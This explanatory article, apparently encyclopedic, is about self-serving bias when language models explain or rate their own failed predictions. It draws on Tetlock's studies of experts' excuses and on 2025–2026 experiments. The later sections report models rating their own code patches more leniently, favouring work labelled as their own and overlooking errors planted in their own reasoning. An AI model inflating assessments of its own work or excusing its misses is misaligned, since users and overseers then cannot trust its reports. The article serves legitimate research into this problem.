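# Self-serving explanations when language models assess their own failed predictions

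## What counts as a failed prediction and a self-serving explanation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event. If the event doesn't happen, the same model will explain what went wrong when a user asks. People tend to take credit for good results and blame circumstances for bad ones, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected predictions from experts on world politics, recorded the excuses they gave when their predictions failed. Researchers have recently begun to look for similar habits in language models, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026. These experiments borrow some terms from forecasting and psychology, and they depend on how a model handles a conversation.

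### A forecast and its resolution

A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Resolution is the ruling, by criteria fixed in advance, on whether the event happened by that date. If a model gives an 85% probability that a bill will pass by 30 June, and the bill passes on 12 July, the forecast resolves as "no".

Whether a prediction can fail depends partly on its wording. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, point out that a pundit who says a politician "could get elected" can claim to have been right whatever happens. They took their questions from a prediction market among Google employees, where every question has an expiry date and a measurable condition, such as a net profit in the first quarter rather than a "successful" quarter. If a question has no expiry date, a forecaster can always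 reply that the event has not happened yet. Without "by 30 June", for example, no delay could refute the bill forecast.

A bill that passes twelve days after the forecast's deadline counts against the forecast as much as a bill that dies in committee, even if the model judged the politics correctly, because the deadline is part of the forecast. A model with strong evidence that a bill will pass but weak evidence about when can give two probabilities, one for passage by 30 June and one for passage by the end of the year.

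A complaint about how a prediction was judged is not always an excuse, because the question can be ambiguous or the ruling wrong. If the question is whether a bill "passes", that might mean a vote in one chamber, a vote in both, or a signature. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) mention mistaken or disputed rulings on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, and an error rate of 1 to 5% in one automated method of resolving questions.

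### What one miss can prove, and what many can

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The bill forecast scores (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. If the bill had passed in time, the score would have been (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

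Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they hold. If the bill's true chance is 85%, a forecast of 85% has an expected score of 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225 = 0.1275. A forecast of 100% raises that to 0.15, and a forecast of 50% raises it to 0.25. Paleka and colleagues give b(1 − b) as the general formula for the expected score of a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b. So even a forecaster who knows the exact odds should expect a penalty, which in the 85% case is usually 0.0225 and occasionally 0.7225.

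The bill's failure proves little about whether the forecast was sound, because sound 85% forecasts fail 15% of the time. A model that had excellent grounds for 85% and a model that wrote 85% when it should have written 40% receive the same score, and either can truthfully answer that it had left a 15% chance of failure. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the matching point about success, that training a model on one realized outcome can reward luck.

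Many forecasts can show much more than one can, because they can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about fifteen of a hundred forecasts at 85% should fail. Forty failures would be hard to blame on luck, at least if the events were mostly independent.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of failed prediction. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it rated its chance of settling each at 50% or higher. The model gave a probability for each conjecture and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with defective statements, which left 87. The model's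 probabilities implied about 54 successes, but it settled only 9. If the probabilities were correct and the problems independent, the chance of so few successes would be about 1 in 10²⁴.

The average Brier score was 0.351, worse than if the model had answered 50% every time. If its probabilities had been correct, the expected score would have been about 0.22, based on the averages the researchers give for each probability band. The model solved three of the eight problems rated between 80 and 89%, the range that includes the bill forecast.

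Some of the problems shared proof strategies and could fail together for one reason. The figure of 1 in 10²⁴ treats them as fully independent, so it should not be taken literally. Even so, the shortfall is too large and too general for this to excuse the forecasts, since the success rate fell below the stated probability in every band. The model's probabilities were far too high overall, but it ranked the problems tolerably. In about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, it had given the solved problem the higher probability.

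Not every model is this overconfident on every subject. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence as average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers, and reports that this gap varies with the set of questions and grows as the questions get harder. In the mathematics study, the gap was about 51 percentage points. For football matches, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities that models gave for a home win, a draw or an away win, but it first averaged the probabilities from seven model versions, which could hide a poorly calibrated one. The same model's record on other bills would be a better guide to the 85% on the bill than its record in mathematics.

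A forecast can also be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the next pope. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others has worse calibration but a more useful forecast. In this case, the more useful forecast also gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

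### Three questions after a miss

Once the bill has failed to pass by the predicted date, a user might ask the model whether it was right, why it was wrong, or what it will do differently. These questions are easy to confuse, and the answer to each needs a separate check.

The model was wrong because its prediction did not come true, so answering "Broadly yes, since the bill did pass" would be inaccurate. The user may have been asking whether 85% was a reasonable figure at the time, but the result for one bill cannot settle that.

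Explaining why the model was wrong means explaining both what held up the bill and what led the model to produce 85%. News reports can show only the first. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction for the reasons that models give alongside their forecasts: an audit can test whether the evidence supports the forecast, but it does not establish that the stated reasons produced the number.

When a model says what it will do differently, it is making a claim about its future forecasts, and only those forecasts can test it. Its answers also need to be consistent with each other. A model might write that nobody could have foreseen the delay and then promise to allow for such delays in future. If the delay really was unforeseeable, it is not obvious what the model could change.

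### Internal and external causes

An internal attribution explains a result by the forecaster's own judgment, and an external attribution explains it by outside circumstances. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008) review the psychology in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*. They count ability, skill, traits and effort as internal causes, and luck, other people's actions, the weather or the economy as external ones. They add that the distinction partly reflects foreseeability, because people tend to see the causes of their bad results as things they could not have predicted.

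If a dispute over an amendment pushed the final vote on the bill into July, "An amendment dispute delayed the vote" is an external attribution, and "I gave too little weight to how often amendments delay votes" is an internal one. Both can be true of the same twelve-day delay, so some explanations will fit both categories. Khaitan and colleagues also give both kinds of explanation in the mathematics study. They trace some of the misplaced confidence to the model's habit of mistaking a plausible first step for a full proof, and some to ambiguous sources and out-of-date literature.

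A forecaster can make an internal attribution and still admit little. *Revisiting the relationship between attributional style and academic performance* summarizes the theory of the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who also classified causes by whether they last and whether the person can control them. "I misread the calendar this once" is internal, but it describes a passing slip and doesn't call the forecaster's general competence into question.

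### How a true excuse can be self-serving

The amendment dispute did delay the vote, so the excuse is true. Confirming this doesn't show whether the excuse is self-serving, which depends on what the model writes about other cases.

Suppose a second bill, also forecast at 85%, passed on 29 June only because the opposition unexpectedly dropped an amendment. If the model credits that success to its careful reading of the votes but blames the first failure on the amendment, it is acknowledging luck only when its forecast fails. Or suppose another model made the identical forecast on the first bill. If the first model attributes the other model's miss to overconfidence but its own to an unlucky dispute, the facts cannot account for the difference.

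An explanation is self-serving if it protects the explainer and the explainer uses it more often for its own failures than for its own successes or for others' failures. Experimenters can measure this by comparing how often a model attributes the outcome to circumstances in each case. A model that attributes every outcome to circumstances, including its own successes and other models' failures, may be explaining them poorly, but its explanations are not self-serving by this definition.

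An honest model would blame bad luck for its misses more often than it credits good luck for its hits. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event an 85% chance and it doesn't happen, the cause is often a surprise, whereas if it does happen, things have usually gone as the forecaster expected. Comparing how a model explains its own miss with how it explains someone else's identical miss controls for this difference, because the facts are the same in both cases.

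Here, "self-serving" describes a pattern of output and assumes no feelings or motives. Even in people, the motive is disputed. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that self-serving attributions are in many instances not deliberate and probably not even conscious. One mechanism they review requires little vanity. People mostly expect to succeed, so they see no need to explain success. When they fail, they look for a cause but tend to overlook their own ability, because it was the reason they expected to succeed.

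*A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* cites evidence that fits this account. People who expect to do badly tend to attribute their successes to luck and their failures to lack of ability, which is hard to explain by a wish to look good. By contrast, *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory* reports a favorable bias even when participants weren't asked about causes, and describes expectations as an unlikely source of it. Most psychologists now think that motives and ordinary reasoning both contribute. A language model might produce the same pattern for simpler reasons, such as having learned from a lot of human writing in which people explain their failures this way.

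### Turns and fresh sessions

In a conversation with a model, the user's messages are called user turns and the model's replies are called assistant turns. The developer often puts instructions, called a system prompt, before these turns. The model generates each reply by processing the text of the conversation so far. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the conversation.

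A small change in the prompt can therefore change the answer greatly. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they gave the same model, with identical weights, a system prompt stating that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October.

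A new session starts without the text of earlier ones. If a model promises in July to allow for amendment disputes, the promise has no effect on a forecast in a new session in August unless the user pastes it in or the software saves notes and inserts them. Xu and colleagues describe forecasting systems that store experience externally like this instead of changing the model's weights.

The same arrangement affects what makes a forecast the model's own. Within one conversation, the 85% appears in an earlier assistant turn. In a fresh session, a user can paste in the same words and attribute them to a colleague, or a researcher can put another model's forecast in the assistant turn. An experimenter can thus keep the forecast and the outcome the same and change only whose forecast it appears to be. This is much harder to do with a person who remembers making the forecast.

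## How human experts explained their failed forecasts

In the early 1980s, liberal political advisers in the United States tended to regard President Reagan as a menace, while conservatives assumed the Soviet Union would last. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and six years later the Soviet Union was gone. Advisers on both sides explained away what they had predicted. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock said this looked like an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people don't correct their views whatever happens.

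Explanations like these are hard to study if the original prediction was vague or was never recorded. Tetlock therefore asked experts for their forecasts, waited until the deadlines had passed, and then asked what they now thought.

### Forecasts on three countries

*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reported two studies of professional observers of world politics. Study 2 followed forecasts by 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada. In 1988, the Soviet specialists forecast how the Communist Party would develop over the next five years. The South Africa specialists forecast in 1988 and 1989 whether white minority rule would continue. The Canada specialists forecast whether the country would lose Quebec, its mainly French-speaking province.

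After the forecasts came due, Tetlock interviewed the experts again and had them rate their agreement with a series of statements on 9-point scales. He then compared the experts whose forecasts had failed with those whose forecasts had come true.

| What the experts rated (9-point scales) | Inaccurate forecasters | Accurate forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions had changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
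| The forecaster was unlucky on timing | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Forecasting politics is not a worthwhile exercise | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in their own understanding of the situation | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The experts who had been wrong agreed much more than those who had been right with the first three statements, all of which give a reason to discount a failure. But they were almost as confident in their own understanding of the country. Their average confidence ranged from 6.3 to 7.1 across the three countries, compared with 6.5 to 7.6 for the experts who had been right.

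The blog post *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, which discusses Tetlock's 1999 follow-up paper, reports that experts who were at least 80% sure of a forecast were right only 45% of the time.

The interviews also covered the close-call claim, the excuse that the predicted event almost happened. Specialists who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian pointed to August 1991, when hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but if it had succeeded, their forecast would have come true. Specialists who had expected white rule in South Africa to continue or harden argued that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. In both cases, the experts who had been wrong found the close call more convincing than those who had been right did.

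Canada was an exception, because the two groups there did not clearly differ in their close-call claims. A likely reason is that 49.4% of Quebec's voters supported sovereignty in the 1995 referendum, so even a specialist who had correctly predicted that Canada would hold together could hardly deny that it had nearly broken up.

In the South African case, the two groups did not clearly differ in their use of the off-on-timing excuse, which is that the predicted event will still happen, only later. This excuse works best when the forecaster predicted a change that hasn't happened yet. A specialist who had expected white rule to survive would have had to argue, after Mandela's election in 1994, that it would return.

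Tetlock had only 26 to 29 specialists for each of these countries, and fewer in each group once he divided them by accuracy, so a few individuals could have produced either exception. Still, both exceptions suggest that the experts gave some weight to the facts when choosing excuses, rather than agreeing with every available excuse in every case.

### Seven excuses

Tetlock continued collecting forecasts for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). In a typical question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a governing party losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election.

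Tetlock catalogs the excuses in the book's fourth chapter and calls them belief-system defenses. In a chapter-by-chapter review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte counts seven of them. In the invented examples below, a forecaster makes each excuse for an 85% forecast that a bill would pass by 30 June. The details differ from row to row.

| Excuse | The claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
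| Conditions not met | The forecast depended on a condition that never held, so events did not test it. | "I assumed a vote in May, and the leadership never scheduled one." |
| Outside shock | An improbable event from outside interrupted the expected course. | "A banking crisis took up the whole of June." |
| Close call | The predicted event almost happened. | "The bill fell two votes short on 29 June." |
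| Off on timing | The forecast was right except for the date. | "It passed on 12 July." |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can forecast events of this kind. | "No one can tell what a legislature will do." |
| Right mistake | The error was the safer one to make. | "It was better for companies to prepare too early than too late." |
| Bad luck | The forecast was sound, and the unlikely outcome occurred. | "Fifteen in a hundred such forecasts fail, and this was one." |

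In Tetlock's 1999 paper, some experts argued that the conditions for their forecasts had not been met. One argument was that "real shock therapy", a sudden and complete move to free markets, would have prevented a bout of hyperinflation if a government had tried it. An economist who had predicted that shock therapy would work could then say that the prediction remained untested. Some experts argued that only their timing was off, and that hardline communists might yet win in Moscow or the European Union might still fall apart.

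The 1999 paper listed five defenses, which did not include the right mistake or bad luck. The right mistake is the only one of the seven that does not defend the forecast's accuracy. An analyst who overstated the danger of an attack can admit the error and argue that understating it would have been worse. That may be a good reason to take precautions, but Tetlock had asked for probabilities. An analyst who believed the chance of an attack was 10% but answered 40% to be safe was recommending precautions and presenting the recommendation as a forecast.

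Bad luck and outside shock are easy to confuse as excuses. A forecaster who blames a shock names an event, so others can check whether it happened and whether it mattered. Only a longer record of forecasts can test a claim of bad luck, because the forecaster need not name any event.

Some of the excuses are also hard to reconcile. If the Soviet hardliners nearly won in 1991, an expert who predicted their victory can claim to have understood the forces at work. But if politics is hopelessly unpredictable, nobody understood those forces, and coming close was an accident. An expert may use either argument, but using both for the same forecast is hard to justify. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* raises a similar objection to the experts who concluded that prediction was nearly impossible, since they had assigned such high probabilities to begin with. An expert who held that view from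 the start would have divided the ten points almost evenly.

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, describes forecasters who began the project thinking they were good at forecasting. By the end, they sounded like radical skeptics, who doubt that anyone can forecast politics.

### Need for closure

Tetlock also wanted to know which experts made the most excuses. For the 1998 paper, he scored the experts on a composite measure of need for closure and simplicity. Need for closure is a preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. In the theory Tetlock used, people with a high need for closure "seize" on an explanation early and then "freeze", keeping it despite contrary evidence. He expected such experts to prefer simple accounts that make the past look inevitable, and to defend those accounts when a forecast failed.

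In Tetlock's Study 1, experts considered how history might have gone differently. Some of them believed in neorealist balancing, the theory that when one state threatens to become too powerful, others combine against it. On this theory, Hitler was bound to fail. Tetlock then proposed alternatives that threatened the theory, for example that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. An expert could reply that Göring would never have done so, that Britain would have won anyway, or, in the most popular reply, that a German victory there would not have changed the larger result.

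Experts committed to a theory rejected close calls that threatened it, especially if they had a high need for closure. Tetlock calls this the "I was not almost wrong" defense. In Study 2, experts with a high need for closure were also the most willing to accept close calls that rescued their failed forecasts, which he calls the "I was almost right" defense. An expert who believed that small events seldom change the course of history should have been reluctant to treat either a hardliner coup or a bombing campaign as decisive. But these experts tended to accept that small events could change history when that helped their case and to reject the idea when it did not.

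Political loyalties produced a similar split. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, liberals in Tetlock's 1999 research believed that fairly minor events could have made the Soviet Union much better, while conservatives believed the same about South Africa.

In the 2005 book, Tetlock describes the same contrast in thinking styles using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's image of hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many things and combine them. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs relied more on the seven excuses after serious mistakes. They also made more mistakes, and often bolder ones, so they had more to excuse. But the two groups disputed about equally often whether events had confirmed or refuted a forecast.

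Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. He asked them how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then determines how much the outcome should change their confidence.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view of Soviet politics. Her view gives a hardline turn an 85% chance, and the rival view gives it 40%. If the turn does not come, she has seen something that her view gave a 15% chance and the rival view gave 60%. Her confidence should fall to

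(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.50,

a drop of 30 percentage points. If the turn does come, the same calculation with 0.85 and 0.40 raises her confidence to about 89.5%, a gain of 9.5 points. The failure should move her about three times as far as the success, because she expected the success and the failure came as a surprise.

According to LeCompte, after a failed forecast, foxes changed their confidence by 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem prescribed, and hedgehogs by only 19%. After a successful forecast, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 80%. In the example, a fox would lose about 18 points of confidence for a miss and gain about 6 for a hit, while a hedgehog would lose about 6 and gain about 8. A hedgehog who was right half the time could therefore become steadily more confident, although by Bayes' theorem that record should have destroyed the hedgehog's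 confidence. These figures are averages, and some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

In the 1999 paper, Tetlock found that mistaken experts who relied heavily on the defenses tended to keep their confidence, while the others tended to lower it. Experts also defended themselves more when their original confidence had been higher. These findings don't show that the excuse came first. An expert might keep her confidence because she has found an excuse, or look for an excuse because she doesn't intend to give up her view.

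Tschoegl and Armstrong's explanation depends less on personality. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo producing economic forecasts for a Swiss bank's clients, and he noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. He sums up their approach as consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog who drifts toward the consensus is no longer useful to such a client. On this account, hedgehogs are often wrong because they represent an unusual view, and they need excuses to stay credible while doing so.

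Tetlock's data give this account only limited support. LeCompte notes that some hedgehogs said they aimed to sway opinion rather than to be accurate, but this motive was unrelated to thinking style or accuracy. The experts were also answering a researcher's survey, with no clients involved and, as Collins points out, no public shaming to fear. Still, a habit learned in front of clients could carry over into a private interview.

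Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls parsimony, explaining a lot with a little, a core scientific value, but says a style that suits basic science may do badly at forecasting messy events. He contrasts parsimony with what the economist Albert Hirschman called self-subversion, the willingness to entertain thoughts that damage one's own position. For example, a liberal might grant that the Soviet Union could still exist if Reagan had not been president, or a conservative that it could have collapsed without him. Tetlock considers this habit integral to how superforecasters, the most accurate participants in his later forecasting tournaments, think.

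Experts can also make a different mistake from the hedgehog's, by finding too many alternatives and close calls plausible. In an exercise that Collins describes, Tetlock asked experts for the probability that Canada would break up, then had them divide the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy. The original probabilities added up to 1, as they must, but those for the detailed scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. When the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1 again, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

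### What the contrast between hits and misses shows

Tetlock warned against treating the excuses as bias by definition. Each is a possible objection to the way a forecast was tested, and in a given case it may be correct. For example, the 1991 coup did take place, and economic reforms do sometimes fail because governments carry out only half of them. The ratings can show whether experts used an excuse more when their forecasts had failed, but checking whether the excuse is correct is a separate matter.

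On average they did, by 3.2 points for changed conditions, 1.6 for timing and 3.0 for dismissing forecasting. But some of these gaps are better evidence of a self-serving habit than others.

The gap between forecasters who were wrong and those who were right is widest for the explanation that conditions changed. This gap is probably the weakest evidence of self-serving bias, because even honest forecasters meet more surprises when their forecasts fail. The gap for bad timing is weak evidence too, since someone whose forecast came true by the deadline has little reason to blame timing.

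The dismissal of forecasting is more revealing because politics in South Africa was equally predictable for those who forecast it correctly and those who did not, so both groups were judging much the same thing. Each expert's own result was only weak evidence of how predictable politics is, and the experts could also consider how their colleagues had done. A gap of 3 points on a 9-point scale seems large for an honest difference in judgment, though nobody can convert such a rating into the probability that Bayes' theorem would require.

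Close calls are an even better test, at least on the Soviet Union and South Africa. Whether the hardliners nearly succeeded in August 1991 does not depend on what anyone predicted in 1988. If experts who had been wrong say that it was close, and experts who had been right say that it wasn't, at least one group is mistaken, though the ratings do not show which. The accurate experts also had a reason to understate how close it was, since a near success for the hardliners would have made them almost wrong. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, they very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong.

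The two groups could also have disagreed about the coup for the same reason that they disagreed in 1988. A specialist who always thought the hardliners were powerful would expect a crackdown, and would later see the failed coup as a near success. Another who thought the Party was hollow would expect it to weaken, and would see the coup as a farce. Both would be applying a consistent theory, not necessarily protecting a reputation. Tetlock could not randomly assign experts to be right or wrong, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether an explanation was an excuse or a belief the expert already held.

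In the 1999 paper, he asked experts how they would react if a research team announced a discovery, and randomly varied which side of a historical argument the discovery supported. Experts examined it skeptically only when it contradicted their views. Because the versions were assigned at random, the difference cannot come from the kind of expert who happened to be wrong. Hedgehogs openly defended the double standard, arguing that a challenge to established knowledge deserves extra scrutiny. This argument has some merit, since anyone with good reasons for a belief should want stronger evidence from a report that contradicts it. But LeCompte adds that hedgehogs were also less responsive than foxes to the quality of the contrary evidence, which is hard to reconcile with careful scrutiny.

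More recent experiments on close calls found a similar pattern. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* describes two preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plan in advance) with 1,927 participants in the United States. Participants judged how much blame Presidents Trump and Biden deserved for catastrophes that never happened, such as a nuclear attack. They assigned more blame when told the catastrophe had nearly happened, and this made a bigger difference to people who opposed the president in question. Participants were blaming someone else and had no forecasts of their own to defend, so the experiments support only the general point that people give near misses more weight when it suits them.

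The most useful comparison is between how experts treated their own failed forecasts and how they treated their rivals'. Collins reports that experts commonly asked Tetlock not to hold a near miss against them, but almost nobody asked him to do the same for others. An expert who sincerely believed that near misses should count for something would want the rule to apply to everyone. This comparison is looser than one between two people who made the same forecast, because the rivals had missed on other predictions, some of which may not have been near misses. But it compares failures with failures, so it avoids the main weakness of comparing hits with misses.

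The hedgehogs' changes of mind also suggest that they applied their excuses selectively. If an outside shock really did derail a forecast, the failure was about equally likely on the expert's view and on the rival's, so by Bayes' theorem her confidence should barely move. A small revision after a miss might therefore only mean that the excuse was good. But an expert who thinks politics is too chaotic for a miss to count against her view has no grounds for letting a hit count in its favor, and after their hits the hedgehogs revised their confidence by 80% of the amount the theorem prescribed. Giving them credit for near misses closed the accuracy gap with the foxes only when the adjustment was implausibly large.

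Tetlock's experts also risked no money on their claims. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* discusses his work alongside a 2005 experiment by the economists Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, in which people chose between a prize for finishing in the top half on a vocabulary test and a 50% chance of the same prize. When real money was at stake, people switched from overconfidence to underconfidence if the test was unfamiliar, but the effect was weak when the money was imaginary. If Tetlock's experts had been required to bet on their next forecast, they might have reported less confidence in their understanding of politics than the 6.5 they gave.

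## How models rate work they recognize as their own

Tetlock's experts could not deny that the Soviet Union had collapsed, so they argued about what the collapse proved. A language model might not get as far as explaining a failure, because it may judge its own work too favorably to recognize one. Researchers have mostly tested this on computer code and arithmetic, where a test or a calculation shows whether the work was right, much as the outcome does for a forecast.

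### The same patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates the same output more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, a tendency they call self-attribution bias. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from August 2025.

In the experiment on correctness, a model received a bug report and the relevant files, and wrote a patch to fix the bug. The software's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. Without seeing the test results, the model rated the patch on a ten-point scale, where the top rating meant the patch should pass every test.

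The researchers varied where the patch appeared. In the baseline, it appeared in a user's message in a new session, with no sign that the model had written it. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply. In the previous-turn version, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it.

To see how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, the researchers used a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. (The 71% for ranking solved above unsolved problems in the mathematics study is the same kind of figure.)

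When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh session, it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same turn (AUROC 0.89) and about 8 in 100 when it rated them after a previous turn (AUROC 0.92).

The AUROC fell because the failing patches' ratings rose more than the passing ones'. Adding one point to every rating would have left it unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. But anyone using the ratings to decide which patches to accept would still find it harder to tell broken code from working code.

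The arrangement of the conversation did not have this effect by itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, each placed as if Claude had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across the other pairs of models, too, the inflation was largest when a model rated its own patches. A commenter on *Self-Attribution Bias*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, wondered how much of the effect came from the rated text appearing in the conversation twice. These results count against that explanation, because repetition alone should also have inflated the ratings of another model's patches.

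All ten models showed the bias in at least one task, though not in every task. It was weaker and less consistent when models answered questions than when they wrote code. In multiple-choice questions, they tended to rate an option higher after picking it. A forecast of 85% is more like a multiple-choice answer than a code patch, so the coding results may overstate the effect on forecasts.

### Position and stated authorship

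Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a model that it wrote a piece of code changes how it rates that code. In fresh sessions, they asked models to rate the security risk of insecure patches. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across these conditions. Risk ratings fell much further when the model had actually written the patch earlier in the conversation.

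The researchers also varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could generate before it rated the security of a patch, and found no consistent effect on the bias.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a possible reason why a model might react to its own text even when the text isn't labeled as its own. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from the other four models. Every model was most certain about the next word when reading its own answers. In the model they examined most closely, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, certainty rose further when the text appeared in the assistant turn. The version of Llama without chat training showed almost no difference in certainty between its own text and other models' text.

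When asked, the models could also report that someone else had inserted text into their replies, but this ability relied on a different internal mechanism. That would fit the finding that telling a model who wrote a text has a different effect from where the text appears in the conversation, but the link is a guess because G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to rate anything.

Labels seem to matter more when there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated these sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. A set labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same set attributed to "another language model", whoever had chosen it.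 All ten models gave higher ratings to sets labeled as their own.

When the sets were unlabeled, the models showed no general preference for their own after the researchers adjusted for set quality and each judge's strictness. Earlier studies often reported such a preference, but they compared different texts, and a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, report that correcting one flaw in such comparisons could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Experiments can avoid differences in text quality by keeping the rated text the same and changing only how the conversation presents it.

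The two findings on labels conflict less than they seem to. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, while half a point out of ten, which Khullar and colleagues treat as small, is about 5%. A label may therefore have a modest effect in both cases, while actual authorship within the conversation may have a larger one. A label also doesn't raise every rating. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered the feasibility rating.

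### An identical error under different roles

A model can notice an error and still rate the work too generously. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model explicitly identifies and rejects a wrong statement, which is a stricter test than a rating. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's written reasoning and then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the false step, character for character, as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory. The instruction to audit was the same in every version.

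The experiment tested nine models on three kinds of problem, in 12 combinations with 30 problems each. In 10 of the 12, at least one outside role significantly increased the share of errors the model flagged, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The table shows some of the results for arithmetic.

| Model | Error only in its own reasoning | Repeated as a user's message | Repeated as a memory note |
|---|---|---|---|
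| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% | 93% |

The increases for gpt-oss-20B, a model trained to reason at length, were not statistically significant, partly because it already flagged most of the errors. In a smaller check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in every version. The researchers kept only problems on which the model let the error stand when nobody asked for an audit, so the results show what effect changing the role can have in such cases, but not how often models overlook their own errors in ordinary use.

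Chen and colleagues argue that the models can check the claim, and that they fail to flag the error largely because of the chat format. Many of them silently worked out the right figure and gave a correct final answer without mentioning the wrong step. On this account, they lack "addressability", the ability to treat a statement in their own reasoning as something separate that they can name and reject. Chat training gives models a lot of practice in responding to what users and tools supply, but little in contradicting a sentence from their own reasoning.

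The controls mostly support this account. Repeating the error inside the model's own reasoning raised Qwen's rate by only 7 points, so repetition did not account for the gain. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%. Putting the repeated claim in plain brackets, after the word "NOTE" or between meaningless tags raised the rate to 33–40%. The memory role raised it to 70%.

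Another possible explanation is self-protection. The model may be reluctant to find fault with anything it takes to be its own, perhaps because it learned from people who defend their work. But self-protection doesn't easily explain the effect of the brackets, which made errors easier to flag without attributing them to anyone else. It also doesn't explain why a model would silently correct a step it was supposedly defending.

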